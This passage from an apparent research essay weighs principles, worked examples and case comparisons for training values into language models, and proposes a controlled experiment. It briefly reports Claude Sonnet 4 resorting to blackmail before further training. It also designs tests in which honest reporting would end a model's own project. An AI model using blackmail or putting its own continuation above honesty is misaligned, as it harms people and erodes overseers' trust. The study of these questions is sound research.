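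Much less evidence comes from training. *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (Petrov, 2025) tested a small model that judges how two sentences are logically related. The model scored nearly 90% on ordinary items, but only 75% on a *contrast set*, in which small changes to the items alter the right answers. After training on a few contrasting items, it scored nearly 90% on the contrast set as well. However, the training did not require the model to compare items, and the test items were of the same kind as the new training items.

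Developers also train models on pairs of better and worse replies to the same message. This is closer to casuistry than to comparing Dana with Marcus, because only one reply in each pair shows the value. Google DeepMind found that training on such pairs did not consistently work better than training on good replies alone. No published study seems to have trained a language model to compare two cases of the same value and tested whether it learned more than it would from seeing the same cases separately.

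Ordinary training may already do some of the work of comparison. A model usually learns from a batch of B examples at a time, and in the simplest method each step changes its parameters by

Δθ = −(η/B) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here −∇Lᵢ is the direction in which example i alone would push the parameters, and η sets the size of the step. Pushes that many examples share add up, while those specific to one example mostly average out. With Dana and Marcus in the same batch, the step would favour what their stories share, including incidental details, even without an instruction to compare them. If this is right, explicit comparison will add less for models than it does for people.

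### Worked examples for capable models

If expertise reversal carries over to AI, examples should help strong models less than weak ones, and may even hold strong models back. Nearly all the evidence is about examples in prompts.

Several results fit the prediction. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples no longer improved strong models' mathematical reasoning and mainly showed them how to set out their answers, though examples may still help weaker models. Wang and colleagues found that one worked example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by about 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), Thieffry and Martinc asked models to rate how hard texts are to read. One labelled example per difficulty level raised the rank correlation between the models' ratings and the correct levels by 0.080 when models answered at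 once, but by only 0.016 when they used built-in reasoning. On the study's other measures, the benefit of examples was only about 1.3 times as large without reasoning as with it.

Other results don't fit as well. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) found that eight examples raised the score of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, from 12% to 41% on questions about dates and times. GPT-5-nano scored 77% with two examples and 66% with eight, which looks like expertise reversal. But the study counted missing answers as wrong. For models reached through a company's online service, which presumably include GPT-5-nano, 22 of 500 answers were missing with two examples and 88 with eight. Without the missing answers, both scores would be roughly 80%, so the decline may not be real.

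*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found that correct examples of an unsuitable kind did the most harm to smaller models and on harder tasks, which is the opposite of expertise reversal. *Precedent-Informed Reasoning* (2026) found that the best number of examples depended on the model and the type of task.

Even when AI models and human experts show similar results, the causes probably differ. *PRIME* (2026) suggests that larger models benefit less from examples because pretraining has given them a kind of expertise. In Kalyuga's account, though, experts do worse because they use working memory on guidance they don't need. The models in the chair problem did worse because they mistook the new problem for the old one, an error more typical of a novice.

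None of this shows that capable models need fewer demonstrations in training. An example in a prompt helps with the current answer but leaves the model's parameters unchanged, while training on an example changes what the model tends to do later, without the example present. A model can therefore benefit from training on examples of things it can already do. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, became far less likely to resort to blackmail after training on advice it had written itself.

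### Whether pretraining supplies the concepts

People given short lessons in statistics applied them to everyday problems, apparently because they already had a rough version of the rule being taught. If models learn similarly, teaching principles should work best for values that pretraining has already covered.

Pretraining seems to cover most moral concepts well. Liu and colleagues measured how closely a model's internal activity for each of 66 values resembled its activity for every other value. The pattern was similar in four models from two families, with an average correlation of 0.84. A developer who writes "be candid" therefore doesn't have to teach the concept from scratch. But a lesson about the concept may still not spread as intended, since the written descriptions of the values hardly predicted the side effects of training on them.

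The charter experiment allows a rough comparison between a familiar aim and an unfamiliar one. The charter was new to the models, while their training data included a great deal about making money. Documents about profit held up better against contrary demonstrations than documents about the charter. Familiarity may explain the difference, but simplicity may too, because finding the lowest price is much easier than applying a list of rules.

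Familiar concepts can also get in the way. Jose and Stastny found that documents could not break the link between cheating and bad character. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a study by Ji and colleagues in which later training quickly erased behaviour that models had learned from fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining lasted much better. So a principle that refines an idea from pretraining has an advantage over one that contradicts such an idea, because the pretrained idea tends to persist.

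A learner also needs to know how to turn a rule into action. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on the text of short invented programs and then asked them for the programs' results. Models that only read the text learned little or nothing about running the programs. They did better when they first studied 100 programs together with examples of what those programs did, and then read 100 new programs without examples. After both stages, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters ran the new programs correctly 37% of the time, and reading one program taught it about as much as seeing up to 100 examples of what that program did.

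In a further test, GPT-4o learned invented ciphers best from a mix of program text and examples, even though the examples over-represented certain settings. The text corrected the bias in the examples, and the examples helped the model use the text more reliably. However, programs have exact meanings, and principles about values are nearly always written in ordinary language. Cook and colleagues found that models learned less even from programs when the programs were described in ordinary language instead of code.

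### Learning in a prompt and learning in training

The analogy could also fail because models learn so differently from people. Worked examples help beginners largely because searching for a solution uses up working memory. A model in training has no comparable limit across examples, because each example changes its parameters and doesn't need to be held in memory afterward.

Something like overload does occur within a prompt. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave five small open models the same problems in clearer and less clear forms. Average accuracy on math word problems fell from 90% to 55% when the researchers mixed up the sentences of several problems. This supports writing clear prompts, but the study didn't test whether models also learn more from clearer text in training.

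Models also see far more examples than children do. Children in the honesty experiment heard one story about George Washington, while Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 demonstrations. With so many examples, choosing the best pair may matter less than making sure they don't all share an unwanted habit.

Perhaps the most important difference is that a model can draw different conclusions from the same text depending on whether the text appears in its prompt or its training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. One set of texts described invented celebrities and always gave the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington" and then the film she directed. The test gave the description and four names to choose from. The model was nearly always right when all the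 texts were in its prompt. After fine-tuning on them, it was nearly always wrong, because it chose names that had come after a description in other training texts.

The gap was smaller in a richer set of 2,200 documents about an invented system of categories. Fine-tuning alone on these documents produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in them supported the same conclusions. Drawing several conclusions about a category from a single fact remained hard with either method.

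Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap between fine-tuning and prompting by having a model read the texts in a prompt and write out what followed from them, then adding these conclusions to the training data. In many cases, fine-tuning then worked better than prompting. Developers do something similar when they expand a constitution into thousands of documents about particular settings. The result suggests this might be necessary because a model may not work out what a principle implies just from training on it. The experiments used facts and simple procedures, not values, and did not include models that reason before answering.

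### An experiment that would test the question

Most studies that teach values to models change several things at once, such as the format, the amount of text and the reasons it gives. A cleaner experiment would teach one value and vary only how the training text presents it. The value could be, for example, telling people what they need to know and can't check for themselves.

*C-VARC* (2025) already uses part of this design. It compares models trained on two sets of 5,000 questions and answers, with three training runs for each set. A model wrote one set of questions from the names of values and the other from concrete rules of thumb. It then wrote the answers without access to the value names or the rules, so it could not favour one set.

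For the new experiment, researchers would write several thousand cases and agree on the right conduct in each. A single model would then turn this material into seven versions of a set of conversations, each version with the same number of tokens.

| Version | Content of the conversations |
|---|---|
| Principle | The value and its reason, with no cases |
| Separate examples | One case at a time, with no general statement |
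| Adjacent examples | Two cases in a row, with no comparison |
| Comparison | The same two cases, with their parallels pointed out |
| Principle and examples | Half of each |
| Principle and comparison | Half of each |
| Control | Careful work on unrelated subjects |

Judges who didn't know the purpose of the study would rate the answers, and the researchers would discard some until average quality was equal across the versions. All the versions except the control would give the same reasons for the conduct. The researchers could then repeat the experiment without any reasons to see how much the reasons contributed.

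Principles and examples are hard to compare using equal amounts of text, because a principle fits in a sentence and a million tokens about it would be very repetitive. The researchers should therefore train on several amounts, such as 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens. They could then express the value of a principle in terms of examples, as Nguyen and colleagues did, by finding how much text about cases produces the same conduct as text about the principle.

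The tests would measure whether each model can state the value, recognise when it applies and act on it when doing so requires progressively larger sacrifices. Some situations would resemble the training cases. In others, the model would work as an agent, and reporting honestly would end its own project. The researchers would test the models again after further training in which 2% of the examples contradict the value.

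The adjacent examples would show whether any benefit comes from comparing cases or only from seeing two together. Testing a small and a large model would show whether more capable models gain less from examples, and testing an invented value would show how much principles depend on familiar concepts. Each version also needs several training runs, because runs on the same data can turn out differently. Baines and colleagues mostly had only one run per condition. With five runs for each combination of version and amount of text, the experiment would take 105 runs for every pairing of model and value. That is manageable with small models, but probably only the developers of the largest models could afford to run it on them.
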